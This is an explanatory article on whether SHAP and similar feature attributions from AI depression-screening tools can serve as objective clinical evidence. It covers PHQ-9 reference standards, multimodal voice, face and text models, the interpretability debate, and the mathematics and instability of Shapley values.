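# Can feature attributions from AI mental-health screening count as objective clinical evidence?

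## What does an AI mental-health screening tool measure?

AI mental-health screening tools use a recording of a person or data from a wearable device to estimate how likely that person is to have depression or another psychiatric disorder. They may analyze the sound of the voice, the words, the movements of the face, or sleep and activity. Each type of input is called a modality, and many tools combine several. Within each modality, the tool computes features, which are single measured quantities such as the variability of pitch or the average length of a pause. Many tools also report feature attributions, which are numbers for how much a feature or a whole modality raised or lowered the model's output for that person.

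Developers often present AI mental-health screening tools as a source of objectivity in a field that lacks it. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025), a review of 55 studies, states that diagnosis "still depends largely on subjective clinical assessments" and presents AI as a route to objective tools. Most of this work is still research. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, none of them for mental health uses. Whether the tools are objective depends partly on how psychiatrists reach a diagnosis and on what developers use as the right answer when they train and test a tool.

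### Diagnosis without a laboratory test

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnostic criteria for mental disorders. It lists nine symptoms of major depression: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, disturbed sleep, tiredness, a change in appetite, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, slowed or agitated movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. To meet the symptom criterion, a person must have at least five of these during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or disability. Two people with five symptoms each can therefore both qualify while having only one symptom in common.

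A symptom count alone does not make a diagnosis. The clinician also interviews the patient, takes a history, often speaks to relatives, and watches how the patient talks and moves. *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the history adds. A patient's sleep and fatigue scores suggest depression, but the clinician learns in conversation that the patient has slept badly for a week while caring for an unwell dependent. Clinicians also use the history to distinguish disorders that look alike at a given moment. A depressive episode can belong to major depressive disorder, bipolar disorder or persistent depressive disorder, and the clinician can tell which only by asking further questions.

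Specialists outside psychiatry can usually add a physical test to what the patient reports. Norbury and colleagues point out that neurologists have nerve conduction studies, brain images and spinal fluid tests, whereas psychiatry has no established biological markers. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced proposals for a manual that would give biomarkers a formal place. The candidates under review include genetics, brain imaging, markers of inflammation in the blood and digital data from wearables. However, Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *APA explores biomarkers' potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* that blood, genetic and brain-activity markers have not been validated for routine use.

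### Screening and its reference standards

Screening means testing people who have no diagnosis, to find those who need a full assessment. In depression screening, a clinic gives people a questionnaire with a cut-off score fixed in advance. Everyone who scores at or above the cut-off screens positive and goes on to a full assessment, which determines whether they meet the diagnostic criteria.

Expert bodies disagree about whether to screen adults for depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF, 2026) recommends screening all adults without a diagnosed mental disorder or recognised signs of depression. The Canadian Task Force, in *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025), strongly recommends against it. The Canadian panel found one trial in which screening probably made little or no difference to symptoms or quality of life, and two others with very uncertain results. The dispute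 would still apply to an AI tool that did the questionnaire's job faster, because the doubt is about whether patients do better after being screened.

The usual questionnaire is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Each item asks how often one of the nine DSM symptoms has bothered the person over the past two weeks. Answers score 0 ("not at all"), 1 ("several days"), 2 ("more than half the days") or 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. The standard cut-off is 10. Many research datasets instead use the PHQ-8, which performs almost identically but drops the item on death and self-harm and has a maximum of 24. *Item Response Patterns on the Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, a study of US survey data, explains that the item is omitted because a survey interviewer may not be able to help a respondent who reports such thoughts.

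The total score can give a different result from the DSM-like rule that Norbury and colleagues apply to questionnaire answers, which requires five symptoms on more than half the days. A person who has eight of the symptoms on several days and the ninth on more than half the days scores 10 and screens positive, but only one of those symptoms is frequent enough to count under the rule.

To find out how well a questionnaire works, researchers compare it with a reference standard, the diagnosis or rating they treat as correct. For the PHQ-9 this is normally an interview. In a semi-structured interview, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, a trained clinician asks standard questions, adds others where needed and judges whether each symptom is present. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, in an abstract for the *MEMTAB* symposium (2018), liken this to a guided diagnostic conversation.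 In a fully structured interview, a lay interviewer reads a script word for word. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a short, fully structured interview designed to include too many people rather than too few.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The Canadian Task Force estimates the results for 100 people who fill in the PHQ-9 with a cut-off of 10. Eleven of them have major depression, and 9 of those test positive, a sensitivity of 9/11 or about 0.82. The other 89 do not have it, and 76 of those test negative, a specificity of 76/89 or about 0.85. Despite these respectable figures, only 9 of the 22 people who test positive have major depression, because 13 people without it also test positive. This proportion, the positive predictive value, falls as the disorder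 becomes rarer.

Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. They estimated a positive predictive value of 23% where one person in twenty has major depression and 65% where one in four does, taking semi-structured interviews as the standard. They also calculated accuracy separately for each kind of interview, always with the cut-off at 10:

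| Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview | 47 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fully structured interview (other than the MINI) | 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| MINI | 33 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The PHQ-9 questionnaire is the same in every row, but its sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.64 when a scripted interview replaces the clinician's judgement. Negeri and colleagues attribute the drop to scripted interviews falsely diagnosing a substantial number of people with depression. The PHQ-9 does not flag these people, so the calculation counts them as misses. An accuracy figure for any screening test, including an AI tool, therefore means little unless one knows which method of diagnosis it was measured against.

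### From a recording to a risk score

*Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (Cenacchi, Richards and Cao, 2025) describes a tool of a common type, trained on recorded interviews with 405 participants in the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC research collections. A camera and microphone record a person answering questions, and a transcript supplies the words. The program first removes the interviewer's turns, then processes the video, audio and text separately.

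For the voice, the tool cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each of 64 frequency bands. It keeps the mean and standard deviation of each band's energy and of its rate of change over the interview, which makes 64 × 2 × 2 = 256 numbers. For the face, the video program OpenFace estimates facial muscle activity, gaze direction and head position 30 times a second, and summary statistics reduce these estimates to 512 numbers. For the text, a language model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together, and the average over all sentences represents the participant.

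The program then puts the numbers on a common scale and joins them into one row of 1,536 values. From this row, an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, calculates a score F_k for each of five bands k of PHQ-8 severity, from minimal to severe. The program converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of band k is exp(F_k) divided by the sum of exp(F_j) over all five bands. A tool that reports a single risk score does the same with two classes, above and below a cut-off.

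In the last step, Cenacchi and colleagues produce the attribution report with SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. Few of the 1,536 inputs have an everyday name. A single dimension of a sentence embedding, for example, does not correspond to a pause or a frown, so anyone writing a report for clinicians has to translate the attributions into named behaviour or add them up by modality.

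Facial features appear among the top contributors in the researchers' SHAP summary, even though they were almost useless for detecting depression on their own. Alone, they reached an area under the curve of 0.516, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. Removing them from the full model lowered accuracy only from 0.852 to 0.848.

Norbury and colleagues built their tool differently and used far more speakers, 30,135 in all. Five of the six authors work at thymia, a London company. Participants read a text aloud and then talked about their recent mood. Neural networks estimated individual symptoms from the sound, timing and words of their speech. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, combined these estimates into probabilities of depression and anxiety. A final step calibrated the probabilities so that, for example, about 75% of people with a score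 of 75% are cases. For speakers who were not in the training data, the area under the curve for depression was 0.842.

With the threshold at 0.5, a positive result was 4.7 times as common among people with depression as among people without it, and a negative result was 0.46 times as common. Those ratios imply a sensitivity of about 0.60 and a specificity of about 0.87, so the tool missed roughly four in ten people with depression. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

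Both tools were trained to predict depression as measured by participants' own answers to the PHQ-8, not by a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Norbury and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for tests against clinicians' labels. Cenacchi and colleagues cite the bias of self-report as a reason for their work and offer "objective behavioral signals" as a complement. The inputs are physical measurements, at least for voice and face. But because the model is trained to predict a self-report from them, a model that succeeded perfectly would reproduce the questionnaire's results, including its errors.

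The participants' words are a second source of self-report. In the larger study, participants described their mood over the past two weeks, which is close to what the PHQ-8 covers, and the researchers acknowledge the overlap. A tool that relies on the transcript may therefore be working partly as a spoken questionnaire. For depression, the sound features alone did as well as the words alone (0.783 in each case), so the voice carries some signal of its own.

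### One patient's report

In an invented example, a woman with no psychiatric diagnosis talks to her clinic's screening program over video for ten minutes. For simplicity, the program uses only voice and face. It learned to predict whether a person scores at least 10 on the PHQ-8. Its average risk estimate for a comparison group is 0.20, and its estimate for her is 0.60. The attribution report assigns +0.25 to her voice and +0.15 to her face. These are Shapley values, which always add up to the difference between a person's estimate and the average, so 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.60.

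If the program is well calibrated, about 60 in every 100 people with her output of 0.60 would score 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Her chance of having major depression is a different quantity and is probably lower, because in the Canadian estimate fewer than half of the people who reached the PHQ-9 cut-off had the disorder.

The two attributions are harder to interpret because they could be read as facts about the model, the patient, or the illness. As facts about the model, they describe how much her voice and face each raised the output above its average. As facts about the patient, they would mean that something in her voice and face is unusual, perhaps a narrow range of pitch and few smiles, which another observer could look for in the recording. As facts about the illness, they would mean that depression has made her voice flatter and her face less expressive. A doctor who writes "objective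 vocal signs of depression" in the patient's notes has chosen the last reading, which could be wrong even if both numbers are correct, since a head cold or a poor microphone could have affected how she sounded.

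## What should an explanation do for a psychiatrist?

The doctor who reads the woman's screening report may want to know how the program reached 0.60, whether the woman is ill, or why she has become ill now. People use the word "explanation" for the answers to all three questions, but a list of attributions directly addresses only the first. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no universal definition of the term and no consensus on whether explainability is necessary.

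### What people mean by interpretability

Developers and researchers use "interpretability" and its near-synonyms for at least five kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Question it answers | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to follow | How do these inputs lead to this output? | Auditors, developers, and clinicians who need to adjust a result |
| A post hoc explanation | Which inputs raised or lowered this output, according to a separate calculation? | Developers looking for faults; clinicians deciding what to check |
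| An output stated as symptoms | Which problems does the patient probably have? | Clinicians and patients |
| A statement of uncertainty | How often are outputs like this one right? | Clinicians and patients |
| Disclosure of training data and test results | Whose data did the developers use, and how well did the tool do, against which reference standard? | Auditors, and clinicians deciding whether the tool suits a patient |

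*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one with constraints on its form. A common constraint is a small number of features, because people can handle only about seven items at once. For example, a doctor could work out by hand the result of a hypothetical screening rule that gives one point each for long pauses, a narrow range of pitch and few smiles, and flags anyone with at least two points.

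A post hoc explanation, such as the SHAP attributions in the woman's report, comes from a separate method that developers apply after training. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used, and plausible if it fits what the reader already believes. A doctor who has only the report can judge whether the explanation is plausible but cannot test whether it is faithful.

Stating the output as symptoms makes a result easier to check against the patient's own account, but it does not make the model simpler. The speech tool that Norbury and colleagues built estimates symptoms one by one, but it still uses neural networks to do so. A calibrated probability helps a psychiatrist judge how far to trust a risk estimate, but not how far to trust the attributions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that attributions have their own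 uncertainty and that researchers have begun to measure it.

Disclosure of the training data can matter more to a clinician than an explanation of any single output. If the developers trained the program on people much younger than the woman, or with a different accent, her doctor has a reason to doubt the 0.60 but could not learn this from her attribution list.

Different users also need the information in different forms. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, write that clinicians need a short summary, patients need plain language and administrators need an audit trail. In a 15-minute consultation, they write, a SHAP plot is "just more data to interpret".

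Putting the plot into words can introduce a different error. The review *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* gives this example of a message for patients from IBM software: "Your sleeping patterns accounted for 60% for this prediction". A patient could easily take this to mean that poor sleep is 60% of her problem, when the figure describes only how the software arrived at a score. The review also reports that users' trust rose by up to 35%, which is an improvement only if the trust is warranted.

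Kandala and colleagues propose using a language model to combine the attributions with clinical guidelines and the patient's history in a readable narrative. They cite a suicide-risk system that already turns SHAP results into text following a standard assessment framework, and they warn that language models can invent statements. Even when every statement is true, the narrative may include clinical reasoning that the risk model never used, which would make it more plausible but no more faithful to the model.

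### Causes and reasons

As Gough (2023) describes in *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*, the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers distinguished explanation from understanding in the early twentieth century. In Jaspers's sense, we explain phenomena by repeatedly observing that they occur together and inferring a causal rule. We understand a mental event when we grasp through empathy how it arises from another. His examples are the anger of a man under attack and the jealousy of a betrayed lover, which make sense without a statistical study.

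Jaspers wanted psychiatrists to go beyond ordinary sympathy by observing gestures and behaviour closely, questioning patients directly and reading what they had written about themselves. He also thought that understanding had limits, and he looked to biology to explain symptoms that a patient's life history could not. One example is Capgras delusion, in which a person may believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse.

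Gough rejects the view that the study of the mind needs its own method, independent of natural science. Psychiatrists want to generalise about how people become depressed as well as to make sense of one person's first episode. But Gough sees great merit in Jaspers's idea of using disciplined empathy to learn about patients.

An attribution list gives a psychiatrist neither kind of account. It is closer to explanation, because the model's rule comes from regularities across many people. However, those regularities connect voices and faces with questionnaire scores, and may not reflect a cause of illness. The list contains nothing about the woman's reasons because the program receives no information about them.

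According to *The epistemic harms of empathy in phenomenological psychopathology*, Jaspers also classed gestures and speech as objective symptoms, since an observer can perceive them, and the patient's inner life as subjective. In this sense, the woman's flat voice would be an objective symptom, while any hopelessness behind it would be subjective, and the doctor would have to ask her about it.

### What a formulation contains

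Psychiatrists try to bring causes and reasons together in a clinical formulation, an account of why this patient has these problems now, which they use to plan care. According to a handbook from the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in London, two experts who assess the same patient may write similar summaries but different formulations, because a formulation analyses the case rather than just describing it (quoted in Owen, 2023, *What is formulation in psychiatry?*).

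The 4P model is one way to structure a formulation. The psychiatrist sorts causes into predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors, and looks for each type in the patient's biology, psychology and social situation. Treatment then targets the factors that can change.

Suppose the doctor interviews the woman from the screening example. She has felt low and slept badly since she lost her job four months ago. Her mother had depression. She thinks the dismissal proved she is incompetent, so she has stopped applying for work and avoids her old colleagues. She now drinks most evenings. Her sister visits every week. In a formulation, the doctor might write that her family history made her vulnerable, losing her job set off the episode, drinking and isolation are keeping it going, and her sister's support protects her. Her belief that she is incompetent makes her withdrawal understandable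 in Jaspers's sense. The doctor can use this formulation to plan treatment, such as helping her drink less, examining the belief in therapy and, if she agrees, involving her sister.

Her attribution list contains two items, +0.25 for voice and +0.15 for face. It would be the same if she had never lost her job, as long as she looked and sounded the same in the recording. It does not include the order of events or what the dismissal meant to her. It also offers no obvious target for treatment, since teaching a patient to vary her pitch is not expected to cure depression. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* (Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu, 2026) similarly criticizes AI tools in general for not yet accounting adequately for life events.

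The same two numbers could come from a patient with Parkinson's disease, which can flatten the voice and reduce facial expression. Owen describes a diagnostic rule, drawn from Jaspers and the psychiatrist Kurt Schneider, under which the psychiatrist considers whether an organic disease could account for the symptoms before diagnosing a disorder that the disease can mimic.

Owen notes that formulation is difficult because research on causes deals with groups, and a factor that causes depression in many people may have played no part in a particular patient's illness. Owen suggests checking that the factor is present in the patient, that studies have found it to have a large effect, and that the complaint changes when the factor changes. The doctor can apply the last check to the woman's drinking by asking whether her mood improves in weeks when she drinks less. The +0.25 for her voice was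 calculated for her individually, but it describes only the program's output for her recording and doesn't show that any of the three conditions is met.

Formulation has weaknesses of its own. Owen quotes a leading British textbook that calls the concept "too muddled for the examination room". The 4P model has fallen out of use, and it is hard to apply because many causes are unknown or have small effects. If two experts formulate the same case differently, no laboratory test can settle which is right. Software at least applies the same procedure to every patient, as a developer could fairly point out, but that consistency cannot make up for facts missing from the program's input.

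### Is tested accuracy enough?

A clinic might still want to use attributions to check the model, even if they cannot replace a formulation. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should instead use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the original model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users cannot tell which ones.

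An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could have produced the same pattern.

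Unlike such an approximation, SHAP values add up exactly to the output they describe. But they are still a summary, so Rudin's argument about outside information applies to them. Suppose the woman had a cold on the day of the recording. Under the invented three-point rule, she scores one point for her pitch and one for her smiles. The doctor can cancel the point for pitch, which leaves one, so she no longer screens positive. The doctor cannot correct the opaque program's estimate of 0.60 by subtracting pitch's Shapley value of 0.25, because that value is an average, not the amount by which the output would fall if she had no cold.

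Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin reports, algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1%. Many screening tools use sound, video and text, where meaningful features are harder to define. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can make even deep vision models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

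Blackman and Veerapen argue against Rudin that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but a developer with a few hundred recordings is unlikely to find the best model overall, and a simpler form can prevent a model from fitting chance patterns in the sample. *AI with insight* (Smrke and Klén, 2026), an editorial on 11 articles about explainable AI in health care, concludes that transparency and performance can coexist. Its example for depression is a speech model with four features, which had high sensitivity but only moderate ability to distinguish people with depression from those without it. This example shows that a transparent screening model is feasible, but not that it matches the best opaque ones.

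The philosopher Alex John London argues that well-tested accuracy can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen describe him as a figurehead for this side of the debate. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although they do not fully know how it works. Theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, which clinical trials later refuted. London concludes that careful testing is often more reliable than the theory behind a treatment, and that choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

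Cinà and colleagues reply that developers can both test a model and explain it. An explanation may even save the cost of a trial by showing beforehand that a model is clinically implausible. They also doubt the comparison with drugs. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate radiography machines, because the users of a complex device need to know enough about how it works to control the ways it can fail.

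Blackman and Veerapen quote another reply from the literature: a model's test results may not carry over to a new hospital as well as a drug's do. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers can reveal such limits by disclosing how they trained and tested a tool. A wrong result can still come with an explanation that seems rational.

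London's argument is harder to apply to depression screening because "accuracy" there usually means agreement with a questionnaire or an interview, and the result depends on which one the researchers choose. Trials of lithium, by contrast, measure whether patients do better. An equivalent trial of a screening program would test whether patients it screened ended up healthier than those it did not. London calls for trials with clinically meaningful outcomes, so an accuracy figure alone would not meet that standard.

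Doukas, Galanis and colleagues (2026), in *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry*, prefer interpretable models whenever performance is comparable. They argue that when diagnosis rests on subjective report, clinicians have no objective standard against which to check an opaque output. An interpretable model would help a doctor notice when a result rests on a bad reason, such as background noise. But it would not supply the missing standard, because it would still learn the errors in its training scores.

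### Explaining a single case

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to using post hoc explanations for decisions about individual patients, but see them as useful for studying how a model behaves overall. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems and find their biases. In a single case, the user often has only intuition to judge whether an explanation makes sense. The woman's doctor may find +0.25 for voice reassuring because it fits depression, even if the program was responding to a poor microphone.

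Rudin illustrates this problem using a photograph of a dog given to an image classifier. Heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" highlighted essentially the same parts of the picture. They showed which parts the classifier used, but not how it used them.

Cinà and colleagues answer that this criticism applies mostly to data such as images, in which a single pixel has no meaning. A blood glucose level has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible basis for a prediction. Screening tools use both types of data. A clinician can interpret hours of sleep or average pause length, but one of the 768 numbers in a sentence embedding is as meaningless alone as a pixel. A total attribution for "voice" is like a heat map, because it shows where the evidence came from but not what the model detected there.

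Even when a feature is meaningful, the doctor still has to judge whether the explanation is plausible. Cinà and colleagues accept that people more readily believe explanations that confirm their views, and they recommend better training for users. They compare the problem to p-values, which researchers often misuse, though few would abandon significance testing for that reason.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) concedes that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding, which roughly means knowing how a model's outputs respond to its inputs without knowing the internal steps. Hatherley and colleagues also expect explanations to make clinicians working with AI more accurate and to help them justify their decisions. This is a good answer to the charge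 that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but experiments are needed to show whether clinicians become more accurate. A doctor who cites a reason that the model did not use has justified the decision badly, and Ghassemi and colleagues object that the doctor cannot tell when this has happened.

### Trust, consent and accountability

Many psychiatrists want explanations because of their duties to patients, apart from any legal requirement. The article *Psychiatry in the age of AI* describes a program that rates a patient's suicide risk as high but cannot identify the behaviour behind the rating. The clinician and the patient may doubt the result. If the rating leads to harm, it is unclear whether the developer, the data supplier or the clinician is responsible. Chen and colleagues warn that patients may lose trust in a treatment plan if they cannot understand the AI's part in it. Doukas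 and colleagues add that clinicians struggle to justify decisions based on an opaque output, and that patients cannot give properly informed consent.

Blackman and Veerapen dispute these arguments. They argue that patients can consent to a treatment without knowing its mechanism, as they do when doctors treat an illness whose cause is unknown. People can also trust a tool because it has a good record, and in one study the public trusted accurate systems more than understandable ones. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque tools with clinical practice guidelines, and argue that clinicians can exercise due diligence without an explanation. They think many critics confuse a tool that nobody can explain with a tool that makes decisions on its own.

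This reply is largely convincing for the woman's screening result. Before she agrees to the recording, she needs to know what the program will record, how often it is wrong and what will happen if she screens positive. If she does, the doctor interviews her, and the reasons for any treatment come from that interview.

A warning about suicide is a harder case because the doctor may have to act at once. If the program rates the risk high and the doctor rates it low, a score alone gives the doctor nothing to investigate. If an attribution pointed to a passage where the patient talked about giving away her possessions, the doctor could ask her about it, even if the attribution described the model imperfectly. Doukas and colleagues would allow an opaque model where it is materially more accurate, provided that its users are told explicitly what nobody can explain about it and that clinicians have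 a defined way to override it.

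## How are feature attributions calculated, and how stable are they?

An attribution can help a doctor decide what to ask a patient even if it describes the model imperfectly, but how much it can be trusted depends on how it was calculated. Developers of clinical AI most often use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP methods on this idea, with the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

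### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S is a set of features that leaves out i. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are available, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is added. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In that bracket, |S| is the number of features in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1).

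For the woman in the screening example, the program has two inputs and four possible sets:

| Inputs available | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Voice only | 0.40 |
| Face only | 0.30 |
| Voice and face | 0.60 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of 1/2. If the voice comes first, it raises the estimate by 0.20 and the face then adds 0.20. If the face comes first, it raises the estimate by 0.10 and the voice then adds 0.30. The voice's attribution is therefore (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25, and the face's is (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15.

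The estimate would fall by 0.30 if the program lost her voice and by 0.20 if it lost her face, but neither figure in the report shows this. Together, the two inputs raise the estimate by 0.10 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley calculation splits this extra 0.10 equally between them. A program that simply added 0.25 for the voice and 0.15 for the face would produce the same report, so the doctor cannot tell that the inputs interact.

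Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output. An absent feature receives zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The proof is a good argument against dividing credit by an improvised rule, but it assumes a given value function v, which the developer has to choose.

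Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that exact Shapley values can mislead even when v is clear. One of their examples, with clinical labels added here, is a rule with three yes-or-no features. The rule flags people with long pauses if the recording comes from the clinic, and people who rarely smile if it comes from home. It does not flag a man who records himself at the clinic, makes no long pauses and rarely smiles. If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the average output is 0.5, and the man's attributions are −0.25 for being at the clinic, −0.375 for making no long pauses and +0.125 for rarely smiling.

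The rule does not use smiles in clinic recordings, yet they receive credit because in some orders they are added before the place of recording, when they could still affect the result. The value of +0.125 is correct as an average over orders, but a doctor would be wrong to take it to mean that the man's lack of smiles had counted towards his result. Huang and Marques-Silva also found the opposite case, in which a feature that matters to the prediction has a Shapley value of zero.

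### Many features, and other methods

The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features can form about a million sets, and the 1,536 inputs of the three-modality depression tool described earlier can form about 10^462. SHAP therefore usually has to estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) divides the main strategies into sampling, regression and shortcuts for particular types of model.

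Sampling draws random orders and averages the changes in output. The regression method, Kernel SHAP, switches features on and off in many combinations, records each output and fits a weighted linear equation to the results. A combination with k of the M features switched on has a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. Lundberg and Lee show that with these weights the equation's coefficients are the Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, such as XGBoost, Tree SHAP uses the trees' structure to avoid most of the repeated runs.

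Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's estimates with exact values on classifiers small enough for exact calculation. The estimates essentially never matched the exact values, and even the feature rankings almost never matched. The classifiers were simple logical functions, so the size of the error could be quite different in a speech tool. Developers who need only one number per modality can avoid this error by calculating the values exactly, because six modalities have only 64 possible combinations.

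Integrated gradients is an alternative for neural networks. It changes all the features together, in small steps, from a baseline to the patient's values. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output rises as one feature rises, and it averages these gradients along the path:

attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the model, x is the patient's data, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. These attributions also add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output. Suppose the woman's estimate is 0.20 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.10ab, where a (voice) and b (face) each run from 0 for an average person to 1 for her. This matches all four estimates in the table. On a straight path, integrated gradients gives 0.25 for her voice and 0.15 for her face, the same as the Shapley calculation.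 On a path that changed all of her voice before her face, each would get 0.20.

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, attention weights set how much information each word or moment takes from the others. Developers like to display these weights because the model already computes them. However, the weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a highlighted sentence raised or lowered the risk estimate. They also don't add up to the output, and later layers can cancel the information passed through.

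### Choices that change the answer

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Four choices developers make are especially important for screening tools.

An attribution explains why an output differs from a **baseline**, which may be a row of zeros, an average person or a sample of real people. The woman's baseline of 0.20 was the average estimate for a comparison group. Suppose the developer instead used people already attending a psychiatric clinic, whose average estimate was 0.40. Many of them also have flat voices, so hers stands out less. The estimate might be 0.45 with her voice alone and 0.50 with her face alone, which would give attributions of 0.075 for her voice and 0.125 for her face. Her face would now have the larger attribution, even though her recording and her estimate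 of 0.60 had not changed.

**Filling in absent features.** To calculate v(S), the developer has to run the model without some of its features, but most models need a value for every feature. The developer can fill in the absent values from other people chosen at random, or only from people who resemble the patient on the available features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the second method, but estimate them by assuming that the features are independent, which reduces it to the first. Random filling can create impossible recordings, such as one with many long pauses and hardly any silence. The model was not trained on such recordings, so its output for them may be meaningless. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) develops estimates that account for the dependence.

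**Correlated features.** Random and matched borrowing give the same attributions only when features are independent. Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the risk for a narrow pitch range and does not use pitch variability, but the two always go together in real voices. With random borrowing, range receives 0.20 and variability receives nothing. With matched borrowing, each feature can be inferred from the other, so each receives 0.10. Random borrowing is better for a developer who wants to know what the model uses. Matched borrowing shows which facts about a patient go with a high output, but it can credit a feature that the model does not use. Even a feature that the model uses may be a suppressor, which helps only by correcting another feature.

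When features interact, the total credit a modality receives can depend on how finely the developer divided it. Suppose a model adds 0.30 to a person's score only when they have a narrow pitch range, long pauses and few smiles all at once. If the developer treats these as three features, each receives 0.10, so the voice gets 0.20 and the face gets 0.10. If the developer treats each modality as a single feature, the voice and face get 0.15 each. If the rule instead required nine voice features and one face feature, treating them separately would give the voice 90% of the credit. Real models rarely need every feature at once, but less extreme interactions can have the same effect. In the three-modality depression tool, text supplied three times as many inputs as the voice.

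These choices help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better engineering will not remove the disagreement. They propose a ten-item checklist to make researchers state their assumptions. A clinician who reads "+0.25 for voice" without knowing the baseline cannot tell what the 0.25 is measured against.

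### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, follows Jacovi and Goldberg in holding that researchers can measure whether an explanation is faithful, and not merely plausible, without asking people's opinions. They intervene on the model and check whether it behaves as the explanation implies. There are several ways to do this, each with a weakness.

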